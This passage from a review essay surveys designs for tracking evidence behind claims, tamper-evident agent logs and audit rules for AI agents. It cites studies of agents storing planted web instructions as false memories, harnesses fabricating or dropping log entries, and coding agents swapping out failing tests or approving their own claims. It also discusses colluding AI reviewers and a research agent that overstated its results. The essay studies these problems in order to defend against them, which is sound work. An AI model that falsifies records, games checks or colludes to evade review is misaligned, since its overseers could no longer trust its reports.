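| First sufficient set | E1, the vendor's page, and E4, a changelog showing that the default has not changed since version 4.1 | C2 stands on the second set |
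| Second sufficient set | E3, the laboratory's tests of every 4.x release | C2 stands on the first set |
| Required evidence | E5, an audit showing that the product stores data only through Library X, with the default on | C2 falls, although both sets are intact |
| Dependency | The current edition of the storage requirement | C2 falls until someone checks it against the new edition |

The ledger has no links between claims, so C2 can't depend on C1, and the table lists the evidence about Library X directly. This is a serious gap for a record like this one. If someone registered E2 as evidence against C1 but forgot to register it against C2, the ledger would mark C1 as "contested" and leave C2 unchanged. Doyle's method would handle this better because J2 refers to C1.

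When someone rejects E1, the ledger makes the change in a private copy. It finds every record derived from E1 and recalculates the claims that use any of those records. It then blocks draft sentences that rely on a claim that no longer stands, and reopens decisions that cited evidence that is no longer valid. Finally, it checks the copy for consistency and either adopts or discards it. E1's links would not carry over to a corrected vendor page, so someone would have to decide what the new page supports.

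A claim is "stale" if it has lost support, whether or not it has passed an expiry date, and "unsupported" if it never had enough. "Verified" means only that the evidence has passed checks such as whether its files match their digests, not that the experiment was a good one.

On a laptop, working out the consequences of a change took about 0.2 seconds in a ledger with 100,000 claims and equal numbers of evidence records and decisions. The full revision took 65 seconds because the software processes the entire ledger each time and rewrites a 72-megabyte file. With 10,000 claims, the full revision took about two seconds, which is probably fast enough for any single report.

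### How well the support sets worked

Kumar and colleagues tested the ledger on 815 changes to artificial research projects, with every link recorded correctly. They compared it with a version that treats each piece of evidence as sufficient by itself, and with a method that flags everything downstream of a change.

| Method | Fallen claims found | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Invalid sentences left in the draft |
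|---|---|---|---|
| Separate links | 20.5% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Flag everything downstream | 100% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Support sets | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers wrote both the test cases and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its own rules. Separate links were bound to do badly because many of the claims needed several items together. The comparison with flagging everything is more useful. That method wrongly flagged 30.3% of the sound claims that had an alternative set, so people would end up rechecking claims that were still well supported.

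The researchers also wrote programs in the style of Doyle and of de Kleer, and ran them and the ledger on 3,600 changes. The older methods gave the right answer every time, and the ledger did so 3,551 times. About half of its 49 errors concerned sentences it had already blocked. In the rest, two different links between the same claim and evidence had collided, and the ledger withdrew claims it should have kept. These results give little sign that support sets improve on the truth maintenance of the 1980s. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that they do, and present their contribution as a combination of old parts adapted to research.

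A more realistic test used 13 real corrections to nine scientific software projects. In all 13, the claim lost its support when the old result was superseded and regained it after someone attached and verified the new one. But the developers wrote the links themselves and used a simple program in place of a real research agent. A claim can also regain support from a result that contradicts it. One correction, to a prediction tool called TabPFN, lowered the probability of a certain class from 0.700 to 0.206. If the claim had been that the tool favours that class, the new result would have refuted it. The ledger can't detect this, so the person who attaches the new result has to check whether it still supports the claim.

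### Revoking evidence in Stored Is Not Supported

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) is about AI agents that remember things between conversations. He and Yu worry that an agent might read a web page containing a planted instruction, save a summary of it, and later tell the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." The agent does have a stored memory, but no evidence that the user ever asked.

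Their design gives each possible statement one of three statuses. Here they are, adapted to Library X:

| Status | Meaning | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence on record satisfies the rules | "Version 4.1 encrypts stored data by default" |
| Unknown | No evidence that the system may use in this context satisfies the rules | "Version 4.0 encrypts stored data by default" |
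| Unavailable | Someone has erased, sealed or lost a record that the answer needs | "The tester used the default settings", when the only log is gone |

Separate flags show whether the statement is conflicted, out of date or partly withheld from this reader. If two current claims disagree and both have enough evidence, the system keeps both and marks the result "supported" with a "conflicted" flag. The agent must then either disclose the disagreement or decline to answer. Keeping the conflict on record is sensible, but a display that showed "supported" without the flag would be badly misleading.

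To revoke evidence, the system adds a revocation to the record and leaves the earlier history alone. If someone revoked E1 in June, an investigator could still see that C1 had rested on it in May. The system then recalculates what depends on the evidence. A claim keeps its support if

at least one complete set of its dependencies satisfies the rules and contains nothing revoked.

This is very close to the rule in AutoResearch's ledger, but the two designs show different statuses when no set survives. He and Yu's system returns "unknown", which it also returns for a claim nobody has ever looked into, so a reader would have to check the history to learn that someone had retracted the evidence. AutoResearch's ledger marks the claim "stale", which is more informative.

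The paper's best idea is its way of handling copied sources. The system traces each item back to its original sources, or roots. Two items count as independent only if each has at least one acceptable root and they share no roots. The vendor's page and the blog post that copied it both go back to the vendor, so they would count as one source. If a ledger applied this rule before DF-QuAD, C1 would stay at 0.60. The rule can be too strict, though. A blog post that quoted the vendor and also reported a new test would share a root with the vendor's page, so the ledger should record the new test as a separate item.

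The system also checks whether its records changed while the agent was writing. If they did, it rechecks the answer against the current records or, where the rules allow, makes the agent state the time its answer refers to.

He and Yu tested their software on 24 cases they wrote by hand, of which 19 contained a statement that the agent should not make without qualification. The software blocked 17 of these and qualified the other two, which involved conflicts. It let through all five legitimate statements, including one that had lost some of its evidence but kept an independent source. A simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19 bad statements. As with AutoResearch's artificial projects, these results mainly show that the program does what its authors specified. The software reads a ready-made list of roots for each item instead of tracing them through a graph, so the tests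 don't show whether it could find those roots in a real agent's memory.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Alternative support | Circular support | Copied sources | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | One good justification is enough | Safe if the program rebuilds from premises | A copy looks like a second justification | A short chain of reasons |
| Sets of assumptions | Lists every route | A claim that rests only on itself has no set | A copy looks like another set | Clear for a few sets, unreadable for thousands |
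| Grounded extension | Each route is a separate argument | An argument can't be its own only defender | Critics have to attack every copy | An objection and a reply |
| DF-QuAD | Each route raises the score | Two claims can push each other towards 1 | Each copy raises the score | A number |
| Kumar and colleagues | One complete set is enough | No links between claims, so no loops between them | Safe if someone records what the copy derives from | A state and the evidence that was lost |
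| He and Yu | One complete set is enough | The design assumes a graph without loops | Items with a common root are not independent | A status and flags |

Copied sources can cause errors even in methods that don't add up scores. If the ledger lists the blog post as a separate justification for C1, C1 will still stand after the vendor's page is withdrawn, even though the blogger had no other source. Recording that the post derives from the page solves this, because withdrawing the page then also removes the post as a justification.

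For most ledgers, I expect sets of evidence to be the best basis for a claim's status. They can show which pieces of evidence are alternatives and which are needed together, and a reader can see why a status changed, for example "C2 fell because someone withdrew the audit". Links between claims are worth adding, with protection against loops. Attack graphs suit the smaller number of claims that people are actively disputing. Scores might help people decide which claims to review first, but a reader who sees C1 drop from 0.68 to 0.60 can't tell whether someone found new counterevidence or removed a duplicate.

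### What a missing or wrong link does

All of these methods rely on recorded links. If a link is missing or wrong, the status will be wrong too, and the calculation will give no sign of it. In one test of AutoResearch's ledger, Kumar and colleagues left out varying shares of the links between claims and their real evidence, then rejected all the real evidence. With 40% of the links missing, 40.7% of the claims that should have fallen still stood, but the ledger's own count of such claims was zero.

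They also damaged the links in their artificial projects in several ways and measured how many invalid sentences stayed in the draft:

| Damage to the links | Invalid sentences left in the draft |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of links missing | 24.2% |
| False support links added, at a rate of 10% | 23.4% |
| False support links added, at a rate of 30% | 61.2% |
| All joint requirements recorded as separate support | 57.1% |

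One missing link can hide a change from everything further down the chain. False links make a claim appear to have other support, so it survives when its real evidence is gone. Linking everything that looks relevant, to avoid missing links, could therefore make matters worse. The hardest error to spot is recording evidence that supports a claim only in combination as if each item supported it independently, because every item is still linked to the claim.

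The exact percentages depend on how the researchers built the projects, and nobody has measured how often real agents or people get such links wrong. Kumar and colleagues have planned a study with at least 60 genuine corrections, in which annotators would draw the links without seeing the system's version. For each item, the annotators would ask what would have to happen to the claim if that item proved invalid and everything else stayed the same. C2 would fall if the audit of the product proved invalid, so the audit is required. If the laboratory's tests proved invalid, C2 could still rest on the vendor's page and changelog, so the tests are an alternative.

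People may not agree on the answers. The plan treats agreement below a kappa of 0.6 as a sign that the categories are too vague to use. The two experts who rated AI-written defeaters for Rohlinger and colleagues did not reach 0.6, and their task was comparably subjective.

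## Who may write to the ledger, and what its records can prove

Some missing or false links are accidental, but writers can also benefit from them. A vendor that keeps its own ledger could leave out a failed test, and a coding agent could mark its own work as checked. A ledger therefore needs rules about who may add entries and who may approve them, and its readers need to know what they can conclude from its records.

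### How tampering shows in a chained log

In an append-only log, writers may add entries but may not change or delete old ones. A chain of digests makes it possible to detect some breaches of that rule. Each entry stores the digest of the entry before it, so the digest of entry n is

h_n = H(e_n, h_(n−1))

where H is a digest function such as SHA-256 and e_n is the content of the entry.

Suppose entry 3 of a tester's log records that Library X version 4.2 left unencrypted files, and entry 4 records that the tester told the vendor. If someone later changes entry 3 to "passed", its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. To hide the edit, they have to recompute the digests stored in entry 4 and every later entry.

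Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite its chain of digests almost instantly. The tester should give the latest digest, called a checkpoint, to somebody who doesn't control the log. If someone then rewrote the chain or cut off its last entries, it would fail to reproduce the checkpoint. Signing each entry also helps, unless the person rewriting the log holds the signing key.

All of this protects the log's integrity (its entries are the ones the writer originally made) but not its completeness (it contains every event it should). If the tester never entered the version 4.2 test, or entered it as "passed" in the first place, every digest would still match.

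### Intact logs that were false or incomplete

The program that runs an AI agent's tools, called a harness, usually also writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a digest chain to a harness called aider and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified every time, as it had to, because aider falsified each entry before sealing it.

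More worryingly, records also lost content when nobody interfered. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 for this or a similar reason. The problem may not be widespread, though. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

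Reading more carefully doesn't solve the problem. The researchers made one change in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had first refined the changes until a strong model couldn't tell which copy was altered when shown both, so cruder tampering would be easier to spot.

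A second log worked much better. The researchers' test environment recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and a program compared this with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the outside log was an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record was a fabrication. On one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. (Some of those 84 were SWE-agent records with missing replies, so the rules presumably exempted that known gap.)

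Few organisations could run this check today. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework.

### Fixing a claim before checking it

A second log is useful only if people know which claim it is supposed to settle. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when somebody has fixed four things before looking at any records:

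- the policy that the agent should have followed, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

Neither "Our agent is safe" nor the claim by Zhao's hypothetical firm that a person approves every external email can be audited as worded. The auditable version of the firm's claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a permission from the authorisation server, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

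The auditable claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. A firm could check the narrow claim and keep advertising the broad one, so a ledger should show both wordings side by side.

There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is a missing grant, the log that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
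- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and every one of those actions met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these applies. The auditor then has to name the missing record.

Zhao takes the March claim through five states of evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
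| B | Logs from the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway that agree about one email | That email met the policy, but the claim covers all the others too |
| C | An email with a confirmation click in the chat window but no grant in the server's complete log | The claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant number, and no server log for that hour because a storage migration lost it | Undecidable for that email |
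| E | A signed and chained agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the agent's account |

In state D, the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping, not count the missing grant as a violation, because the log may have contained the grant. In state E, the agent's log verifies even though it omits an email, so verifying a chained log doesn't prove that it is complete.

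### Why one party's records can't show that nothing is missing

Zhao also proves that the agent's own log could never have supported the March claim. The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave out actions but never invents them. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as the gateway, is outside that party's control and accurately records whatever passes through.

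Call a rule for reaching verdicts sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Now imagine two possible histories of March:

1. The agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. The claim is true.
2. The agent sends a and b, and also sends c without a grant but leaves it out of its log. The claim is false.

The agent's log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

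The argument applies to a log of any length. Whenever the claim is true, there is another possible history with the same log in which the agent also sent an unapproved email and didn't record it. Signatures and hash chains can't reveal the omission, because it doesn't change the recorded entries. Sending every email through an independent gateway would reveal it, because the unapproved email would appear in the gateway's log.

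The result is lopsided. One proven exception can contradict a claim, but supporting it takes evidence that would have exposed any exception.

The model assumes that records are never invented, but Dai and colleagues' altered harness did invent a sentence. Allowing for invention would still not justify the verdict "supported", since it only adds to the histories that could have produced the same records. It would, however, weaken some contradictions. In state C, the gateway shows that the email went out, but the auditor relies on the agent's own entry to establish that the agent sent it. The model also assumes that the gateway is independent, which may not hold in a small firm, where the same team could run both the agent and the mail system. Zhao has not tested the method in practice.

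The same argument applies to the vendor of Library X. If the vendor's ledger contains ten tests and all of them passed, nobody can conclude from the ledger alone that every test the vendor ran passed. A testing service that numbered each run and kept its own list would make it possible to see whether any runs were missing from the ledger.

### Review rules for code

*Assay* sets out the most detailed rules for writing to a ledger. The software checks claims that coding agents make about their work, and each claim has seven parts:

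c = (p, S, σ, β, e, a, t)

| Part | Meaning | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| p | What the claim asserts | The tests pass |
| S | The modules (parts of the code) it covers | The product's storage module |
| σ | How much code the claim depends on | The module and everything it uses |
| β | The digests of that code | One digest for the storage module |
| e | The evidence | The test command, its exit code, a digest of its output, and the number of tests run |
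| a | Who made the claim, and in what role | A coding agent, as doer |
| t | When | 2 October, 14:10 |

The software records the evidence itself, so the agent can't simply report that the tests passed. If the test command fails, the ledger keeps the claim and marks it as failed.

A module's digest combines the module's code with the digests of everything it relies on, directly or indirectly. A change to shared code therefore makes every claim that depends on it stale, without affecting other claims.

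The ledger has three roles: doer, reviewer and human. Anyone may make a claim, but only reviewers and humans may rule on one, and nobody may rule on their own claim. A new claim has the status "attested". A reviewer can accept it, refute it, escalate it to a human or counter it with a specific objection. Countering changes the status to "contested", and the doer must then respond before anyone can give another verdict. The doer can accept the objection and replace the claim with a stronger one, or reject the objection by naming a concrete harm that the requested change would cause. After three counters, the software escalates the claim, and only a human can settle it.

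The ledger never stores a claim's status. The software works it out from the entries whenever someone asks, so a status can't drift away from its history. Here is how that might look:

| Event (invented) | Status |
|---|---|
| The agent claims that the storage tests pass, and the software records 214 tests | Attested |
| The reviewer objects that no test looks for temporary files | Contested |
| The agent accepts the objection, adds a test and makes a new claim with 215 tests | Old claim superseded, new claim attested |
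| The reviewer accepts the new claim | Accepted |
| Someone edits code that the storage module uses | Accepted but stale |

The last event isn't a ledger entry. The software detects it by comparing digests.

Before new code joins the project, a program called the gate checks whether there is enough evidence. Small changes need passing tests on the changed modules. Larger ones need tests on every module the change could affect, and the largest also need a scan for leaked passwords and a human's approval. In every case, a reviewer or a human must have accepted the evidence.

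Each ledger entry is signed, so the gate can detect a forged or altered one. But as the paper describes the design, nothing chains the entries together, so if someone deleted a whole entry, such as a refutation, all the other signatures would remain valid. The project's version history includes the ledger and should preserve the deleted entry, but someone would have to look for it there.

### How the gate did in tests

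The evaluation of Assay used 12 scripted scenarios with no AI model involved. Three honest changes passed, and the gate blocked all nine attempts to cheat, including forged entries, a fake test command and a doer's approval of its own claim. In one attempt, the doer broke the code and substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the fault. The remaining tests passed, and a careless reviewer accepted the claim. The gate still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before.

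This check only counts tests, so a doer could pass it by replacing the awkward test with a trivial one. The paper proposes tracking individual tests to catch this. The same people designed the checks and the attacks, and an AI agent under pressure might find other attacks.

A second experiment compared ways of deciding when a claim goes stale by simulating changes to four random modules in each of five public projects. Tying each claim to the whole project meant repeating every check, while tying it only to its own module missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. The combined digests missed none, based on the dependencies the software had found, but they required rechecking anywhere from 8% of claims in FastAPI to 82% in Gin.

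### Permission to publish

Assay decides whether code may join a project. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* proposes a stricter promotion rule for publishing text, with six obligations:

- **Evidence:** every required link leads to an authenticated item.
- **Analyses:** the record names each required analysis and identifies its output, or documents that there is none.
- **Measurement:** the record shows whether anyone measured the thing in question.
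- **Approval:** a person with the right authority approved this exact version.
- **Presentation:** the published page includes the claim's registered details, such as its limitations.
- **History:** later challenges, corrections and withdrawals are added in order, without overwriting anything.

Each obligation gets a result of "pass", "fail" or "cannot verify". One obligation can't compensate for another, so excellent evidence doesn't make up for a missing approval. If all six pass, the system issues a permit to publish that exact version once.

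If any obligation does not pass, the completed record is still a valid diagnosis, but it isn't permission to publish. Suppose an editor wants to publish C1, and the policy requires the vendor's documentation for version 4.2, which nobody can open. The evidence obligation would get "cannot verify". The record is still worth keeping because it shows the next person what to look for.

A record can meet the measurement obligation by properly documenting that something wasn't measured, because the obligation only requires disclosure. A permit therefore doesn't show that anyone ran a test.

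A claim's authority doesn't carry over when it is reworded, so an edit that changes a sentence's meaning needs a new approval. Changing the sentence back doesn't make a used permit valid again.

The researchers explored 110,764 states in ten simplified models of the system and found no breach of the rules. They also introduced 76 deliberate faults, which produced the failures they expected. The exercise helped them find a real mistake in an earlier version, which had accepted a proof of approval dated before the approval itself. But the researchers ran the tests themselves, and nobody has tried the protocol in a newsroom or a journal.

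A permit also can't improve the judgement behind it. The paper cites a study of a commercially used checker that let through 291 of 302 answers labelled unsupported. A simpler comparison with the sources let through 41, though it also rejected more supported answers. A protocol that perfectly bound the first checker's verdicts to the published text would have preserved nearly all of its mistakes.

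### Acting on an unsettled claim

Sometimes people have to act before a claim is settled. A company might need to decide whether to ship its product while the conflict over temporary files is still open. Brandes calls the record of such a decision sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it, together with the items it cites, to do four things: explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. His ten questions follow from these uses:

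| Question | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert? | The engineering team: the product is ready for a pilot |
| Why was this unsettled? | E1 and E2 conflict about temporary files |
| What material did the decider consider? | E1, E2 and an audit of the product |
| Who decided? | The head of security |
| Under which rule? | Unresolved storage faults are acceptable only where there is no customer data |
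| What was the result, and for how long? | Approved for an internal pilot until 30 November |
| What does it not establish? | That C1 or C2 is true |
| What must stay true? | The pilot contains no customer data |
| Can someone work through it again? | Yes, apart from the judgement that the audit was thorough enough |
| How can someone challenge it? | Send new test results to the security board |

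Without the seventh entry, someone could later cite the approval as evidence that the product meets the storage requirement.

The decider should make the record at the time. A reader can't distinguish reasons that somebody wrote down months later from an excuse.

Software can confirm that a record has the right fields, but a reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use, and only evidence from outside the record can show whether they are true. Brandes introduced 164 defects into three invented records. His basic format check caught the 51 in which a whole section was missing and none of the other 113. It accepted a record with blanks for the claim, the rule and the way to challenge the decision. Additional checks caught the rest, as expected, since he designed both the checks and the defects.

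In another of his examples, he rewrote a truthful record so that a disputed decision looked unanimous, and the altered record still passed every check. In a further example, the record was truthful but the decider had misapplied the rule. That record also passed, but a reader could find the error by applying the rule to the listed evidence and getting a different answer.

Requiring more fields won't necessarily produce better answers. In one of the 25 real statements that Brandes examined, the platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". He also cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers adjusting or falsifying records.

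### Withdrawing a claim without deleting it

If the version 4.2 test turns out to be right, someone will have to withdraw C1. Deleting it would also remove the explanation for any decision that relied on it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a record format that avoids this. Claims, drafts, datasets and experiment logs are all separate objects with their own identifiers, and every change to them is an event in an append-only log. The current list of accepted claims is only a view, which a program computes from the events:

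| Event (invented) | Accepted claims afterwards |
|---|---|
| An extractor takes C1 from the report | None |
| Judge version 1 reads E1 and records "supported", and a reviewer accepts C1 | C1 |
| Judge version 2 reads E1 and E2 and records "contradicted" | C1 |
| The reviewer removes C1 from the accepted list | None |
| An editor derives a new claim about version 4.1 only, which passes its check, and the reviewer accepts it | The new claim |

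Both verdicts stay in the log with the version of the judge that gave them, so a later reader can see that C1 was accepted before anyone had considered E2. The third row shows that a verdict against a claim doesn't withdraw it by itself. A ledger should show readers a warning between the verdict and the withdrawal.

The format also records exactly which part of the evidence a claim uses. In one of the paper's examples, a draft contains the figure 87.4, but the linked results table contains 84.7. A reviewer could search for failed checks and find the error without reading the agent's whole log. Yin and colleagues suggest measuring whether this saves reviewers time, but have not yet done so.

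Withdrawal raises the completeness problem again. If someone shows a reader the log only up to the fourth-last event, C1 will look accepted and every digest will match. The publication protocol has the same limitation, because someone can show a genuine history that ends at "published" and withhold a later challenge. A reader who needs the current status has to get the latest checkpoint from a party with no reason to hide anything.

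### Reviewers' time and shared mistakes

All of these rules depend on attentive reviewers. Assay is meant to save reviewers time by matching the amount of review to the risk. Of FastAPI's 195 modules, a change to any one of 149 would need only the lightest level of evidence, and a change to any one of eight would need a human's approval. But the savings depend on how the project is built. In Gin, a change to any one of four of the seven modules would need human approval.

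Zhao prefers approval in batches, partly because people who have to confirm every email may stop reading them. That seems sensible for similar documents going to one recipient, but a careless approval then covers the whole batch. Yin and colleagues would keep brief records of most objects and detailed evidence only for selected claims. Somebody still has to select those claims, and a wrong choice would be hard to notice later.

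Using AI models as reviewers can save human time, but it weakens the rule against approving one's own claim. The rule only requires the reviewer to have a different identity from whoever made the claim. As the *Assay* paper acknowledges, two copies of one model can have different identities and the same blind spots.

As a rough illustration, suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad claims. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both miss 1% and three would all miss 0.1%. If instead half of each reviewer's misses are claims that fool every copy of the model, two reviewers would both miss about 5.3% and three would all miss about 5.0%, so a third copy would add almost nothing.

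Using models from different companies should help, but they can share mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' study, models from three companies all overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words. A program that compares two logs doesn't share this weakness, so it makes sense to automate such comparisons first. For judgements that need a reader, a person could recheck a random sample of the claims the AI reviewers accepted.

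Collusion is harder to deal with. A doer and a reviewer under the same control can follow every rule and still approve a false claim. The publication protocol explicitly excludes this problem. An independent log would expose an invented test run, but it would not show that the doer and reviewer had agreed to accept a weak one.

### Privacy in a log that keeps everything

An append-only log can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to keep the content elsewhere and put only its digest in the chain, so that deleting the content leaves the chain intact. Yin and colleagues require that redaction hide the content but not the fact that an event took place, since otherwise a reader couldn't tell private evidence from missing evidence.

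A digest alone may not hide the content it was computed from. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could compute the digest of each one and find the match. Adding a long random value to the content before computing the digest prevents this, if the organisation keeps the value secret and deletes it along with the content. Even then, the remaining entries may reveal who approved something and when.

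A second log creates another store of sensitive information. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and storage time. For the email claim, the gateway could keep the recipient, the time, the sending account and the attachment's digest, but not the email's text.

Organisations can also keep a full record for the people affected and a reduced one for the public. EU law takes this approach to content restrictions. Brandes found that the public database lacked information on how to challenge a decision. This information is rarely private, so a reduced record should normally include it.

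## Testing whether an AI system's claims can be audited

Even a ledger that follows every rule about who writes to it can take so long to check that nobody does. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this problem, the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard, for AI agents that search the literature, run analyses and write reports. An agent meets the standard's basic requirement if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than the agent spent producing them, using only the report, a structured record of the evidence and the cited sources. An agent fails if the reviewer has to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs.

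Rasheed and colleagues' main example of failure is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana. One of its projects aimed to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation, and the paper the system wrote still claimed improved training efficiency. Independent evaluators caught the mistake only after hours of reading code and logs. Rasheed and colleagues compare that effort to doing the research by hand.

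### The graph and its four measures

The standard assumes that the agent produces a graph with three kinds of node:

- A source has a web address or other identifier, an excerpt and a timestamp.
- A reasoning step has an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it.
- A claim has a statement and its location in the report.

Links run from sources to claims, usually through reasoning steps. Each link's type is "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and a "supports" link also has a strength from 0 to 1. To check a claim, a reviewer traces its provenance path by following the links back to every step and source that leads to it.

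Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path. If C is the set of claims and π(c) is the path of claim c, then

PCov = |{c ∈ C : π(c) is complete}| / |C|

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support their claims. P is the set of all pairs of a claim and a source it cites, v(c, s) is how strongly source s entails claim c, and τ is a threshold that depends on the field:

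PSnd = |{(c, s) ∈ P : v(c, s) > τ}| / |P|

Contradiction transparency is the share of real conflicts that the agent reports. K is the set of pairs of sources that contradict each other about something, and D is the part of K that the agent detected and reported:

CTran = |D| / |K|

Audit effort is the average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim. If T_c is the time for claim c and the experts check a sample of n claims, then

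AEff = (sum of T_c over the sample) / n

Because expert time is expensive, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in each path as a quick substitute. The count could mislead, since a claim with no evidence has the shortest path and would look easiest to check.

### The example on retrieval-augmented generation

In the paper's example, an agent researches whether a language model writes more accurate long answers when it looks up documents first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), than when it relies on what it learned in training. The agent finds four sources and makes three claims: that RAG is 14–18% more accurate, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the improvement holds across model sizes and subjects.

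| Measure | Sources linked straight to claims | With explicit reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | 0.33 (one claim of three) | 1.0 |
| Provenance soundness | 0.25 (one citation of four) | 1.0 |
| Contradiction transparency | 0 (neither of two conflicts reported) | 1.0 |

This is a constructed example, not a measurement of a real agent, so the perfect scores in the last column are not evidence that adding reasoning steps works.

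The example is also inconsistent about how to calculate the scores. In the figure's caption, the 0.25 is one valid citation out of four, which fits the formula. In the text, it is one claim out of four with a complete path, but there are only three claims, and complete paths count toward coverage. Both conflicts in the figure are between a source and a claim, while the formula counts conflicts between two sources. The caption names only one conflict that the improved version reports. If both conflicts were still there, the score would be 0.5.

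These would be easy to correct, but as the standard is written, two auditors could calculate different scores for the same report.

### What the measures miss

Contradiction transparency has a more serious problem, because an auditor rarely knows how many real conflicts there are. If an agent reports nine conflicts and the auditor knows of those nine and one more, the score is 0.9. But if the sources contain another 20 that neither noticed, the score should be 0.3. The formula also doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that reported a conflict between every pair of sources would score 1.0. When there are no conflicts, the score is undefined.

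An auditor could plant conflicts and count how many the agent reports, though planted conflicts may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor could also estimate the total number of conflicts from two separate searches. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 conflicts, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's conflicts, so if she also found about half of all the conflicts, there are about 20. This estimate will be too low if some conflicts are hard for everyone to spot.

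The rules for links also limit what the graph can record. Sources can't have incoming links, so the graph can't link E1, the vendor's page about Library X, directly to E2, the test that conflicts with it. It can record that E2 contradicts claim C1 (Library X encrypts by default), but the formula for contradiction transparency doesn't count that kind of conflict. Claims can't have outgoing links, so C1 can't be a premise for C2 (the product meets the storage requirement). An auditor could enter C1 as a reasoning step instead, but the coverage and soundness calculations would then exclude it, even though readers of the report would still see it as a claim.

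Soundness is easy to inflate. An agent with one good citation out of four could add five accurate citations for obvious facts and raise its score from 0.25 to 0.67 without fixing the three bad ones. The measure can also be too strict because it tests each source separately, as Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit does. Publishing the counts and the failed citations alongside the scores would make both problems easier to see.

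### Objections about larger models, cost, logs and delay

Rasheed and colleagues seem right to reject some people's expectation that larger models will make this kind of record unnecessary. They argue that even when an agent's conclusions are correct, a user still has to know which of its dozens of sources supports each one. They are less convincing when they argue that AI systems can't represent support or contradiction because their search tools rank documents by similarity. Ranking by similarity limits the search, but the model then reads the documents and can notice that two of them disagree, even if current models often miss it.

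They cite research in which graphs made agents cheaper to run and more successful. Those graphs helped agents do their tasks, though, so the research provides little evidence about the cost of keeping a graph for auditors. They also say that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim, but a person still has to read the evidence when a check fails.

The AI Scientist's logs recorded what ran but not why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency, so the evaluators had to work that out themselves. This is a reason to doubt the view that ordinary logs are enough. A graph would help only if its reasoning steps reflect how the agent reached its conclusion, and a model can write a plausible step afterwards.

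The last objection is that checking claims during the work slows the agent down. Rasheed and colleagues respond that a short delay is better than a long investigation of a bad report. They give no figures for either, and whether they are right probably depends on how often the checks find something. They also don't report scores on the AAR measures for any real agent. The closest evidence comes from three other projects that tested or demonstrated auditable records using their own methods.

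### XCIENTIST and claim drift

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a system that reviews literature, proposes research ideas, tests them and writes reports. It draws on a graph of evidence from nearly 50,000 computer science papers, keeps a history of each part of a design, and specifies in advance what code, comparisons and results each stage must produce.

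The paper's main concept is claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the system has accepted and the evidence it gives for it. Three relations have to hold:

| Relation | What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
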